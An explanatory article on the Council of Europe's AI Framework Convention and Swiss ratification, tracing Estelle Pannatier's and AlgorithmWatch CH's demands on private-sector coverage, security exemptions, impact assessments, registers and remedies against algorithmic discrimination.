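# Estelle Pannatier on the Council of Europe AI Convention and its ratification by Switzerland

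## What is the AI Convention, and what part does Estelle Pannatier play in the Swiss debate?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention") is an international treaty on the development and use of AI. States that join it undertake to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which its full title also names. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in its field. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg and is separate from the European Union. Switzerland, which is not in the EU, is a member.

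Switzerland signed the Convention in March 2025 but has not ratified it, so it has not yet agreed to be bound by it. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, intends to change Swiss law as part of ratification, and people in Switzerland disagree about how far those changes should go. Estelle Pannatier takes part in that debate as Senior Policy Manager at AlgorithmWatch CH, a Swiss non-profit that campaigns on algorithms and fundamental rights.

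### What a framework convention does

A framework convention sets out general principles and lets each state choose how to carry them out. National law or further agreements supply the detail later. The Convention's preamble recognises this "framework character" and allows for additional instruments on specific issues (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 1 obliges each party (a state, or the EU, that has ratified) to "adopt or maintain" legislative, administrative or other measures that give effect to the Convention's provisions. These measures should match the severity and probability of the harm. Under Article 6, parties apply the Convention's principles in a way that suits their own legal systems.

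Suppose a bank's AI system turns down a loan application. The applicant cannot sue the bank under the Convention, because its duties fall on states. Most of its operative articles open with "Each Party shall". Swiss law treats a ratified treaty as part of domestic law, but Swiss courts let individuals invoke a treaty provision only if it is precise enough to decide a case, and a duty to "adopt measures" rarely is. Enforceable claims will therefore have to come from Swiss statutes, so the implementing law matters more to the applicant than the ratification itself.

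The phrase "adopt or maintain" also lets a state leave its law unchanged where it already does what an article requires, so supporters of ratification can disagree about how many new provisions Switzerland needs. Article 22 allows any party to grant wider protection than the Convention requires.

No court enforces the Convention. Representatives of the parties meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the text (Article 23). Each party reports to the Conference within two years of joining, then periodically (Article 24). Parties settle disputes among themselves by negotiation or other peaceful means (Article 29), and any party can leave at a few months' notice (Article 35). Pressure on a government that does too little would have to come mostly from other governments, its own oversight bodies and its own public.

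### The main duties

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, that may affect the physical or virtual world. The Convention covers "activities within the lifecycle" of such systems, from design to decommissioning. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. The rule for other private actors is looser, and there are exceptions for national security, defence and some research. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Stoyanova connects this scope with the treaty's origin in negotiations between states within the Council of Europe.

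| Article | What each party must do |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | Keep AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations under international and domestic law |
| 5 | Seek to prevent uses of AI that undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice; seek to protect public debate and the free forming of opinions |
| 7 | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy |
| 8 | Have transparency and oversight requirements that fit the context and the risk, including for identifying AI-generated content |
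| 9 | Ensure accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts |
| 10 | Ensure respect for equality and the ban on discrimination; work to overcome existing inequalities |
| 11 | Protect privacy and personal data |
| 12 | Promote reliability, for example through quality and security requirements |
| 13 | Enable, as appropriate, supervised environments for testing AI systems |
| 14 | Provide remedies for human rights violations, including enough information to contest a decision and a way to lodge a complaint |
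| 15 | Guarantee procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights; seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine |
| 16 | Identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout the lifecycle; consider whether certain uses call for a ban or moratorium |
| 18 | Take account of the needs of children and of persons with disabilities |
| 19–20 | Seek public discussion of important AI questions; promote digital skills |
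| 26 | Establish or designate independent oversight bodies with adequate powers, expertise and resources |

These duties differ in strength, as their wording shows. Under Article 15, a party "shall ensure" procedural safeguards, which is a duty to reach a result, but it need only "seek to ensure" that people know they are talking to a machine, which is a duty to try. Article 13 is weaker still, because it only calls upon parties to enable test environments. A party must also assess whether it needs to ban uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, but it makes that judgment itself. A government could satisfy several of these articles by doing fairly little, which is why campaigners who welcome the treaty still fight over the national law that follows it.

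### One ratification out of five

Work on the Convention began in 2019, when a first committee examined whether such a treaty was feasible. A second committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over in 2022 and negotiated the text. The 46 member states took part, as did the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, several other countries, and 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry. A Swiss official chaired the negotiations. The Council of Europe adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

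Adoption fixed the Convention's text but did not make it binding. Under Article 30, five signatories must first ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period.

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June, according to the Council of Europe (2026). No further ratification appears to have followed by early December. In any case, the Convention is not in force in December 2026, because even if four more signatories had ratified it on 24 October, the waiting period before entry into force would have run into 2027.

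The European Parliament consented to the Convention on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The member states' governments approved the conclusion of the treaty on 21 April in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The EU then ratified it on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. At the same time, the EU declared that it would apply the Convention to private actors through its own AI Act.

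The EU's ratification counts as one of the five required, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. None of the EU's member states has signed. Fifteen Council of Europe members have signed, including Norway, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and most of them are small or medium-sized countries. Unless others sign, the three ratifications must come from this group, so a Swiss ratification could help bring the Convention into force.

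### The Swiss timetable

During the negotiations, the Federal Council was already studying whether Switzerland needed AI rules, and it planned to base that study on whatever the Council of Europe decided. On 12 February 2025, the Federal Council decided that Switzerland would ratify the Convention and amend Swiss law as necessary, while work continued on AI rules for particular sectors such as healthcare and transport, according to the Swiss government's *AI regulation* (2025).

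Federal Councillor Albert Rösti, whose department covers communications, travelled to Strasbourg for the signing on 27 March. The Swiss government's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the signature as reaffirming Switzerland's commitment to responsible AI that respects fundamental rights. According to the Council of Europe (2025), Switzerland was the fifteenth signatory.

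The Federal Council first promised to open the consultation on the implementing law by the end of 2026, but the opening is now planned for spring 2027, as Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* reported on 28 October 2026. In the consultation, called the *Vernehmlassung*, cantons, parties and interested groups comment on a draft before it goes to Parliament. On 28 October, the Federal Council took note of the progress so far, and the Federal Office of Communications published a survey of measures in individual sectors and a toolkit for voluntary codes. The draft law is separate from these documents and is the responsibility of the Federal Office of Justice. The government plans to combine binding measures with voluntary commitments, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026).

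After the draft appears, it goes out for consultation, normally for at least three months, and organisations such as AlgorithmWatch CH can submit comments. The Federal Council then revises the draft and sends it to Parliament together with the treaty. Both chambers must agree. They can rewrite the draft law, but they can only accept or refuse the Convention because its text is final.

Under the Swiss constitution, 50,000 voters can demand a referendum within 100 days on a new federal statute, or on a treaty that requires such a statute. Parliament may combine the treaty and the statutory amendments in a single decision, in which case a "no" vote would defeat both. The Federal Council can deposit the instrument of ratification in Strasbourg only after voters approve, or after the 100 days pass without a demand for a referendum. Switzerland elects a new Parliament in October 2027. Given the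 length of the consultation, that Parliament will probably make the decision, and ratification before 2028 looks unlikely.

Switzerland also has two legal choices to make at that point. Each party must declare how it will deal with private actors when it signs or ratifies, and the Dutch record shows no Swiss declaration so far. Federal states may also enter a reservation that adapts their obligations to the division of powers between central government and regions (Articles 33 and 34), though the Convention applies to the central government regardless. Such a reservation could have real effects in Switzerland because the cantons run most policing, schools and hospitals, where public bodies might well use AI to make decisions about people.

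Nearly 30 of the 246 members of Parliament formed a parliamentary group on AI in October 2026, deliberately timing it before the consultation and an international AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The software company Salesforce and the user association SwissAI support the group, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026). Its president, Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party, wants good conditions for innovation and clear guardrails where necessary. AlgorithmWatch CH will compete for the same legislators' attention.

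### Pannatier and AlgorithmWatch CH

AlgorithmWatch CH combines research with campaigning. Its media releases cover a project on discrimination by AI hiring tools, a call for sustainable AI and a critique of loopholes in the EU's AI Act. Its executive director, Angela Müller, also sits on the executive board of AlgorithmWatch, the wider organisation. Pannatier works on policy. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Estelle Pannatier*, she previously developed policy for digital education in Switzerland and worked for the voting-advice platform smartvote, the Swiss foreign ministry and Swiss Radio and Television.

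AlgorithmWatch was an official observer to the Convention negotiations and could attend the plenary sessions, but the drafting group, where the states settled the wording, admitted only potential future signatories. AlgorithmWatch CH's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* describes this arrangement and gives it as the reason for a joint public statement with six partner organisations.

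Pannatier commented on the Convention at the end of that campaign, in AlgorithmWatch CH's press release *The Council of Europe’s Convention on AI* (2024), published on 5 March, six days before the final round of talks. Pannatier, then Policy & Advocacy Manager, said of the Swiss role: "We expect more from Switzerland than a wait-and-see attitude." Pannatier added that Switzerland had to ensure that the Convention effectively protected fundamental rights, especially when companies develop and use AI. Switzerland was chairing the talks while its government waited for their outcome before settling its own policy. The statement predates the final text by two months, so it shows what Pannatier wanted from the negotiations but does not assess the result.

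The same release contains positions that are easy to misattribute to Pannatier. The warning that the treaty might give corporations "a free pass" is a quote from Müller. The demands on national security come from the organisation and from an open letter that more than 90 civil society groups supported. Pannatier promotes these positions professionally and presumably shares them, but they are weaker evidence of a personal view than a signed or quoted statement.

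A third kind of evidence is joint work, and the fullest example is Müller and Pannatier's position paper *Which AI do we want?*. It was published in November 2024 in German (*Welche KI wollen wir?*) and French, with a summary in English. The paper is addressed to the Federal Council and Parliament and appeared three months before the government announced its decision to ratify. Müller and Pannatier want rules that prevent harm and let everyone benefit from AI, without leaving society dependent on the discretion of technology companies. Their demands cover decisions about people, public debate, AI's environmental impact and the market power behind it. Besides legal measures, their programme includes research, education and public infrastructure.

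The paper does not separate Pannatier's contributions from Müller's. Its English summary covers Swiss AI rules in general, without reference to the Convention. The paper therefore shows what Pannatier and Müller want Swiss law to contain, whichever treaty or political occasion leads to that law.

In the AlgorithmWatch CH release, Pannatier wanted a treaty that protects fundamental rights effectively, above all where companies develop and use AI. In a paper later that year, Müller and Pannatier asked for Swiss measures on transparency, discrimination, oversight, legal remedies and accountability wherever algorithms influence decisions about people. The quoted statement and the paper's English summary contain no call for Switzerland to sign or ratify the Convention. The government has since signed it and committed itself to ratification, so their demands are now relevant mainly to the implementing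 law. Under Article 22, Switzerland may meet those demands even where they exceed the Convention's minimum, but the treaty doesn't require it to.

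## Should the Convention bind companies and security authorities?

Pannatier made two public statements on European AI rules in early 2024, while states were still negotiating the Convention. The first was in a January press release, Müller and Pannatier's *Europe’s Approach to AI regulation*, which criticised both the draft Convention and the EU's AI Act. Pannatier said that private companies and "governments' security advocates" had lobbied their interests into these rules. She called this "simply unacceptable" given the many ways AI can affect people's rights. Her examples included selecting job applicants, choosing the news people see online, monitoring migrants and deciding where to send police.

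Müller's quotes in the January release are only about companies. They warn of a "blank check for Big Tech" and describe lobbying money as very likely one reason politicians' promises to restrain these companies fade during negotiations. The remark about security advocates is therefore the clearest evidence of Pannatier's personal view on security exemptions.

There is more public evidence of lobbying by companies than by security authorities. SWI swissinfo.ch, the international service of Swiss public broadcasting, reported that US lobby groups wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken on 24 January 2024 to oppose binding standards for private industry. The press release names no ministry or agency that lobbied for the security exemptions. It says instead that neither set of rules would probably apply to AI used for national security as a result. Outsiders can't easily check the claim, because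 the states' negotiating positions remain confidential, as Stoyanova found when she asked the Council of Europe for them.

In her second statement, in March, Pannatier criticized Switzerland's "wait-and-see attitude". AlgorithmWatch CH's release supported the criticism by citing the government's own foreign policy strategy for 2024–2027, which calls for human rights and the rule of law to apply in the digital space.

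### The open letters and their argument

Each release accompanied an open letter to the negotiators. More than 30 organisations supported the January letter, including the European Broadcasting Union, which joined on 25 January according to its *Civil society coalition calls for a comprehensive AI Convention* (2024). By 5 March the number had passed 90, and academics such as Joanna Bryson and Sandra Wachter had also signed. The DARE network, a signatory that works on human rights education, names four initiators: AlgorithmWatch, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe.

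AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (March 2024) demands that the Convention cover the public and private sectors equally and contain no "blanket exemptions" for national security and defence. The second demand leaves room for special rules on security, since the letter objects to waiving the usual safeguards unconditionally. AlgorithmWatch CH signed as an organisation, but neither Pannatier nor Müller is among the individual signatories.

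The letter argues that the same duties should cover the public and private sectors, because private companies supply most AI systems and often use them too. A human rights treaty that lets states leave companies out would therefore protect people only in part. Suppose a public employment office and a private recruitment agency use the same software to rank candidates. If the software wrongly ranks a candidate last, the harm is much the same in both cases, but a treaty limited to public authorities would help only the candidate at the employment office.

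Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom disagreed, arguing that conventions of this kind traditionally protect citizens against the state and not against other private parties, SWI swissinfo.ch reported. Marc Rotenberg of CAIDP replied that with AI, private companies pose the greatest threat. That is a reason to regulate companies, but it doesn't show that a human rights treaty is the right place to do it.

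The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which consists of members of national parliaments, gave a better answer in its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). It pointed out that the European Court of Human Rights already requires states to protect individuals from abuses by private actors. A treaty on AI could therefore deal with companies without departing from European human rights law. At least in Europe, this also weakens the claim that the Convention might give companies a "free pass", because states would keep these duties even if the Convention left companies out. The Convention's own wording matters more in the United States and Japan, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

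### What Article 3 requires

The first public drafts of the Convention applied to AI activities by public and private actors alike. They also gave individuals specific rights, including a right to human review. According to Stoyanova, negotiators removed both provisions in the draft of July 2023, six months before the first open letter. By early 2024, campaigners were trying to restore what had already been removed.

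SWI swissinfo.ch reported that two options remained before the final round. The EU and civil society groups preferred an "opt-out" option, under which the treaty would bind both the public and private sectors, but states could exempt private companies for a limited time. The United States and the Swiss delegation wanted an "opt-in" option, under which the treaty would apply to the public sector, and governments would merely "seek to ensure" suitable measures for companies.

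The final text of Article 3 (Council of Europe, 2024) is a compromise. Each party must apply the Convention in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines public authorities broadly, from supranational bodies down to municipalities, and extends the full duties to companies that work under public contracts or provide public services. A software firm that assesses benefit claims for a city would be covered.

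For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the Convention's purpose. According to the explanatory report, the state must have measures in place to deal with a risk, not just acknowledge it. Those measures may be administrative or voluntary and need not include new legislation.

Each party must also declare whether it will meet this duty by applying the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time. Norway has chosen the first option, but Stoyanova finds the two hard to tell apart because both let the state choose its own measures.

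Article 3 also contains three exemptions of different breadth:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether an agency or a company carries them out. These activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions.
- **National defence.** Defence is outside the Convention altogether. The wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. On this point the campaign was asking for something that the organisation had avoided since its creation.
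- **Research and development.** The Convention does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The security exemption is narrower than campaigners had feared. The March release from AlgorithmWatch CH warned that states could use the label "national security" for facial recognition in public spaces, AI at borders and the scanning of social media profiles. Under the explanatory report, the Convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems when their purpose is unrelated to security. But the government initially decides whether a case concerns national security, and the Convention has no court that could overrule it.

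The campaign won a duty that states "shall" fulfil, where the opt-in draft had said only "seek to ensure", and a public declaration that others can cite to hold a government to account. It did not win equal coverage of the public and private sectors or a treaty without a general defence exemption. Because the drafting was confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much the letters contributed to the result.

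PACE tried to change the text before its adoption. In a unanimous opinion of 18 April 2024, it regretted the unequal treatment of public and private actors and called it a "significant loophole". It proposed allowing restrictions for security and defence only where "necessary", and deleting the separate defence exemption. The governments adopted the Convention a month later without these changes. PACE had also urged member states to declare that they would apply the Convention fully to companies, and the Forum on Information and Democracy's *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024) made a similar appeal to signatories after adoption.

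### The case for flexibility

Eleven non-European states took part in the negotiations. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired them, argued that other countries would not want to sign a convention designed only for Europe. The Council of Europe's *Rapport explicatif de la Convention-cadre du Conseil de l'Europe sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) gives differing legal systems and traditions as a reason for leaving states some freedom in how they carry out the treaty. PACE accepted this as a reason for the Convention's general wording, but not for the unequal treatment of companies.

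This approach has brought signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, but none of them has ratified. American ratification would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which SWI swissinfo.ch described as almost impossible even before the text was final. So far, European negotiators have weakened the rules on companies for countries that the treaty does not yet bind. How much people in Europe lose depends on their own governments, which can still apply the treaty in full, as Norway has done.

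Supporters of flexibility also point out that companies using AI must already comply with the rules on data protection, contracts and product liability. A federal legal analysis published by BAKOM, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, found that Swiss law applies to AI in full, though ratifying the Convention would still require changes. *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025), from the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, welcomed the government's plan to rely on the existing framework and adjust it selectively. Their argument is a good one against duplicating rules that work, but it is weaker where Swiss law has a gap, as it does on discrimination by private actors.

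The news site Euractiv quoted unnamed sources who said that Schneider, as chair, and the secretariat had promoted American arguments and set opposing ones aside. Schneider told SWI swissinfo.ch that this was unfair: "All sides accuse me of not giving their position enough attention." He described himself as a moderator who could not express an opinion. He also defended excluding civil society from the drafting group, saying that delegates need a setting in which they can compromise. The accusation of bias cannot be checked against the record, which is confidential.

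Pannatier criticised Switzerland as a state and did not accuse Schneider of bias. But "wait-and-see" describes the government's domestic policy better than its conduct in Strasbourg. In *Switzerland's participation in negotiations on artificial intelligence* (2022), the Federal Council committed itself to an active role and approved a negotiating mandate. If the report about the opt-in option is right, the Swiss delegation took a position on companies that was the opposite of Pannatier's.

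### Two ways for Switzerland to implement the Convention

Switzerland now faces the choice that Article 3 leaves open. In February 2025, BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) sketched what a law implementing the Convention could contain, in a minimal and a broader version.

| Subject | Minimal implementation | Broader implementation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private actors in general | More flexible rules than for the state | Duties similar to the state's, though not necessarily identical |
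| Public register of AI systems | Systems that the state uses | Possibly private actors' systems as well |
| Discrimination | Possible further measures, but no extension of constitutional guarantees | Possible new rights and duties, including stronger protection against private actors |
| Impact assessments | Public bodies and a limited group of private actors | A larger group of private actors, more detail and possibly confirmation by an authority |
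| Oversight | Existing authorities, with power to investigate but not to decide or impose sanctions | Wider powers, possibly including decisions and sanctions |

Even the minimal version would place some duties on companies. The explanatory report allows voluntary measures, but BAKOM concludes that Switzerland could not meet its obligations through self-regulation alone. The dispute is therefore about how many companies the law should cover and how much it should require of them. BAKOM expects the broader version to protect fundamental rights more fully and burden businesses more.

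The Federal Council has decided to ratify the Convention, but the draft law will have to show how broadly it wants to apply it. The law firm CMS expects the Convention to apply mainly to state actors. In *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, it predicts that the treaty will affect most companies only in limited cases, for instance when a public authority writes the Convention's requirements into a contract. This reading is close to the minimal version.

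In *Welche KI wollen wir?* (2024), their position paper for AlgorithmWatch CH, Müller and Pannatier call on Switzerland to sign and ratify the Convention and then implement it decisively and ambitiously. This call appears in the full German text but not in the English summary. The paper predates BAKOM's two versions, but its demands on private actors fit the broader one. Müller and Pannatier also ask for bans on biometric recognition in publicly accessible places and on certain forms of predictive policing. These bans would limit how Swiss police can use AI, though the Convention itself prohibits no particular use.

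### Discrimination by private actors

The paper's main demand concerning companies is to extend protection against discrimination to private actors. Müller and Pannatier argue that algorithms can reproduce existing discrimination in society, and that technical corrections alone won't prevent this because the cause may lie in a system's purpose or use as well as in the model. They cite an appeal that AlgorithmWatch CH submitted to the Federal Council in September 2024, asking it to make protection against discrimination a priority in its AI rules. Members of Parliament from six parties and 45 organisations supported the appeal. Müller and Pannatier also call for easier enforcement, including a lighter burden of proof and collective remedies.

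The demand responds to a gap in Swiss law. The Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination, but constitutional rights primarily bind the state. They affect relations between private parties only where they have horizontal effect. This effect is direct when a person can invoke the right itself against another private party. The usual Swiss example is the right of women and men to equal pay for work of equal value, which an employee can assert against a private employer. The effect is indirect when the right works through a rule of private law, such as the Civil Code's protection of personality. BAKOM says that existing law covers discrimination by private actors only piecemeal.

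If a federal office uses a hiring tool that rejects applicants over 55, the constitutional ban on discrimination applies, and that ban mentions age. If a private company uses the same tool, a rejected applicant would have to rely on general rules of private law, with much less certainty of success. The Gender Equality Act would help an applicant whom a company rejected because of her sex, but Switzerland has no comparable statute on age.

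The Convention may not close this gap. According to BAKOM, it would apply to the private sector only where fundamental rights have direct or indirect horizontal effect. Under the minimal version, that includes any cases where Switzerland recognises such an effect in future, but the treaty would not require this. Switzerland could therefore ratify the Convention and still leave the older applicant with the same weak claim against a private employer.

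Extending the protection would also be a much larger decision than regulating AI. Müller and Pannatier want rules that are technology-neutral where possible, so a ban on age discrimination in hiring would presumably apply to human recruiters as well as to software. That would avoid the odd result of a company being allowed to reject someone for their age only if no algorithm was used. But it would also restrict employers' freedom to choose whom they hire, and the Swiss constitution protects economic freedom. Parliament would have to weigh that freedom against protection from discrimination across all private employment.

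## What protection should people have before and after an algorithmic decision?

A ban on age discrimination would help the rejected applicant over 55 only if he knew that software had assessed him and could show that his age had counted against him. In their 2024 paper for AlgorithmWatch CH, Müller and Pannatier therefore also call for checks before anyone uses such a system and easier ways to challenge its results. These are joint positions, and Pannatier's two quoted statements from early 2024 mention neither impact assessments nor remedies.

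The Convention deals with the same matters in Articles 14, 15 and 16, but states can fulfil these articles in very different ways.

### What the three articles require

Article 16 of the Council of Europe convention requires each party to adopt measures for assessing and reducing AI risks. These measures must match the severity and probability of the harm, continue throughout the system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Parties have to consider the views of people whose rights are at stake only "where appropriate", and the same qualification applies to testing a system before its first use or after a significant change.

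The article does not specify who must carry out the assessment and sets no penalty for skipping it. States also decide whether an outside body checks the result and whether the public may read it. The committee that negotiated the Convention has published HUDERIA, a non-binding method for such assessments. Its users first analyse the system's context to see how much scrutiny it needs, then consult the people affected, assess the impacts and plan how to reduce them.

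Article 14 requires "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations, but only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" and in keeping with the party's own legal system. This mostly repeats states' existing obligations. Its rules on information add more. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that relevant information is documented and given to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for them to contest a decision "made or substantially informed by" the system. The word "informed" covers a decision that an official or manager formally takes after looking at a score. People must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

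The procedural safeguards people get under Article 15 depend on the international and domestic law that already applies, so the article creates no general right to a human reviewer. Its notice rule covers people who interact with an AI system, such as chatbot users. It is unclear whether that includes someone whose application a program scores in the background.

### Assessments, registers and audits

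Müller and Pannatier want impact assessments to be compulsory whenever a public body uses a system that makes decisions wholly or partly automatically. Public bodies would also have to set conditions on explainability, fundamental rights and accountability when they buy or develop such a system, before it affects anyone. They would then have to list it in a public register, with its purpose, its model, the people responsible for it and the results of the assessment.

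A register has support outside AlgorithmWatch CH. Two months before the paper appeared, researchers at Universität Zürich (2024) proposed a compulsory register of the systems that public authorities use. Its entries would cover the responsible authority, the data, the algorithm, the effects on the population and the system's supervision. Even the minimal version of the implementing law that BAKOM outlined in 2025 includes a register of state systems. Müller and Pannatier also want the assessment results published, which is a more ambitious demand.

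Publishing the results is also the more useful part, because an authority that assesses its own system has little reason to look hard for faults. If the results are public, a lawyer or journalist can compare what the authority expected with what happened. An authority that uses software to detect benefit fraud could be justified in withholding the exact criteria, since they might help people evade detection, but not in withholding the error rates or a list of the groups most at risk.

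In recruitment, Müller and Pannatier want technical safeguards during development, impact assessments and audits during use, and training for the staff who make hiring decisions. Audits help because they compare results across applicants. Suppose a tool accepts 40 of 100 applicants under 55 but only 5 of 50 older ones. A rejected applicant can't prove anything from one rejection, but an auditor with all 150 results can see that the acceptance rates are 40% and 10% and ask why they differ.

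Article 22 of the Swiss Data Protection Act already requires a federal body or private company to carry out a data protection impact assessment when it plans to process data in a way that creates a high risk for people's personality or fundamental rights. The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) described this requirement in factsheets for a workshop, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025). The body or company must describe the processing, assess the risks and provide safeguards. But it judges for itself whether the risk is high, and the law prescribes no single method.

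There is little outside control. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the body or company normally consults the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner. A private company can skip this step if it has consulted its own data protection adviser, so such consultations are very rare in the private sector. Failing to carry out an assessment brings no direct penalty. The Commissioner has substantial powers but can use them only after learning of a case. The Commissioner can then order an assessment, threaten a fine of up to 250,000 francs for disobeying the order, and suspend or stop the processing.

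The Federal Office of Justice concludes that this assessment alone does not satisfy the Convention. The assessment does not cover AI systems that create risks without processing personal data. It also focuses on rights closely connected with data, such as privacy, and does not directly cover others, such as protection against discrimination, especially in the private sector. The Office therefore treats a separate assessment for AI systems as one of the Convention's central obligations. Müller and Pannatier's basic demand for such an assessment is close to the government's reading of the treaty. How many companies must carry one out and who may read it remain to be decided in the draft law.

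### Notice, reasons and proof

After a decision, Müller and Pannatier want the person affected to be told if an algorithm contributed, even in part, and to have a right to reasons and all the information needed to appeal. They call transparency "only the first step". A claimant may learn that software was involved and still have no practical way to get the decision changed. They therefore want access to remedies to be guaranteed in practice as well as on paper. They add that employers who give employees information and a say must not use this to pass on responsibility.

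The Data Protection Act already gives people some of this protection when a decision is fully automated. Under Article 21, they must be told that the decision was automated and be able to state their views. They can also ask for a human to review it and, under Article 25, request information about the logic behind it. But the Federal Office of Justice says these rights do not cover partly automated decisions, for example when a program produces a score that someone then uses to decide. The Convention does cover decisions "substantially informed" by AI, and the Office considers legislation necessary to close this gap.

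Administrative law gives people more protection against public authorities. With some exceptions, they can present facts, see the file and contest the evidence before the authority decides. The authority must establish the facts itself and give reasons for its decision. These rights apply whether or not the authority used software, but reasons are harder to give when nobody can explain how a system reached its result. The researchers at Universität Zürich suggested choosing suitable models, labelling decisions that involve algorithms and keeping a human responsible. They also asked whether authorities could give less detailed reasons, but doing so would be hard to reconcile with Müller and Pannatier's demand.

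Proof is a bigger problem in disputes with private companies. A person who sues must normally prove the facts behind the claim, while the company holds the software and the data. With a lighter burden of proof, a rejected applicant might only have to make discrimination plausible, for instance with the unequal acceptance rates in the example above. The company would then have to show that age played no part or that it had a valid reason. The Gender Equality Act already eases the burden of proof in this way for pay, promotion and dismissal, but not for hiring. Müller and Pannatier do not specify how far they would shift the burden of proof.

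Collective remedies can help where one applicant may have too little money or evidence to sue, because an organisation can gather many similar cases. Swiss law already lets certain organisations ask a court to stop or declare a violation of their group's personality rights, and the Gender Equality Act lets some organisations seek a declaration of discrimination. These actions do not win damages for the people affected. Müller and Pannatier want collective remedies to be available, but leave open who could sue and whether a court could award compensation.

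The paper presents both demands, a lighter burden of proof and collective remedies, alongside the September 2024 appeal to the Federal Council on discrimination. The 45 organisations, the members of Parliament and more than 70 figures from academia and business supported the appeal. This is evidence of broad support for its goal, but it doesn't show that all the supporters also wanted these two measures.

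The government's reading of the Convention gives Müller and Pannatier a good argument for easing the burden of proof. According to the Federal Office of Justice, the Convention creates no new fundamental rights, but protection against discrimination must be as effective where AI is involved as elsewhere. The Office also acknowledges that opaque systems make discrimination much harder to prove. If software makes an existing right harder to enforce, restoring equal protection may require making discrimination easier to prove. This argument works only where Swiss law already prohibits the discrimination, so it would help a woman rejected because of her sex more than a man rejected because of his age.

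### Two illustrative cases

#### A refused public benefit

Suppose a woman applies for a housing allowance. A program gives her application a high fraud score, and a caseworker who has seen the score refuses the allowance because her income figures are inconsistent.

Under current law, she can ask to see the file, receives reasons and can appeal. But the reasons may mention only the income figures, not the score that prompted the caseworker to look for problems. Because a human made the decision, the Data Protection Act's rules on automated decisions do not apply. If a canton or commune pays the allowance, its own data protection and procedural law replaces most of the federal rules, but she still has the constitutional right to be heard. The Office's longer legal study, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), leaves out cantonal and communal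 law, so it cannot show how well she would be protected in each canton.

The Convention applies in full here because a public authority made the decision. Switzerland must have measures for assessing the system's risks. If the system could significantly affect human rights and its score substantially informed the refusal, the woman must also be able to get enough information to contest the refusal. Both conditions could be disputed. Losing money she needs to live on would probably count as a significant effect, but losing a small subsidy might not. The caseworker could say that the income figures alone decided the case.

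Müller and Pannatier's proposal would avoid much of this dispute. The authority would have to tell her that the system had contributed to the decision, and she wouldn't first have to show that its contribution was substantial. She could then ask for the reasons and the information she needs to appeal. Her lawyer could look up the system in the public register and check whether the impact assessment had found problems, for example that it wrongly flags single parents more often than other applicants.

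#### A rejected job application

Suppose a private company's screening tool ranks a 57-year-old man near the bottom of 150 applicants for an office job. A recruiter reads the top 20 applications and rejects the rest with one click.

If the tool had sent the rejection on its own, the man would have had a right under the Data Protection Act to notice, a hearing and human review. Here, the company can argue that a human made the decision, and he may never learn about the ranking. Even if he does, his age discrimination claim is weak, and he would have to prove it. Besides the Civil Code, he could perhaps invoke the employer's duties under the Code of Obligations. The company may have carried out a data protection impact assessment without checking for age discrimination.

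The Convention would protect him much less than it protects the woman, because Switzerland need not apply Articles 14 to 16 in full to private companies. Even if it did, Article 14 provides remedies for human rights violations, and this rejection might not count as one under Swiss law.

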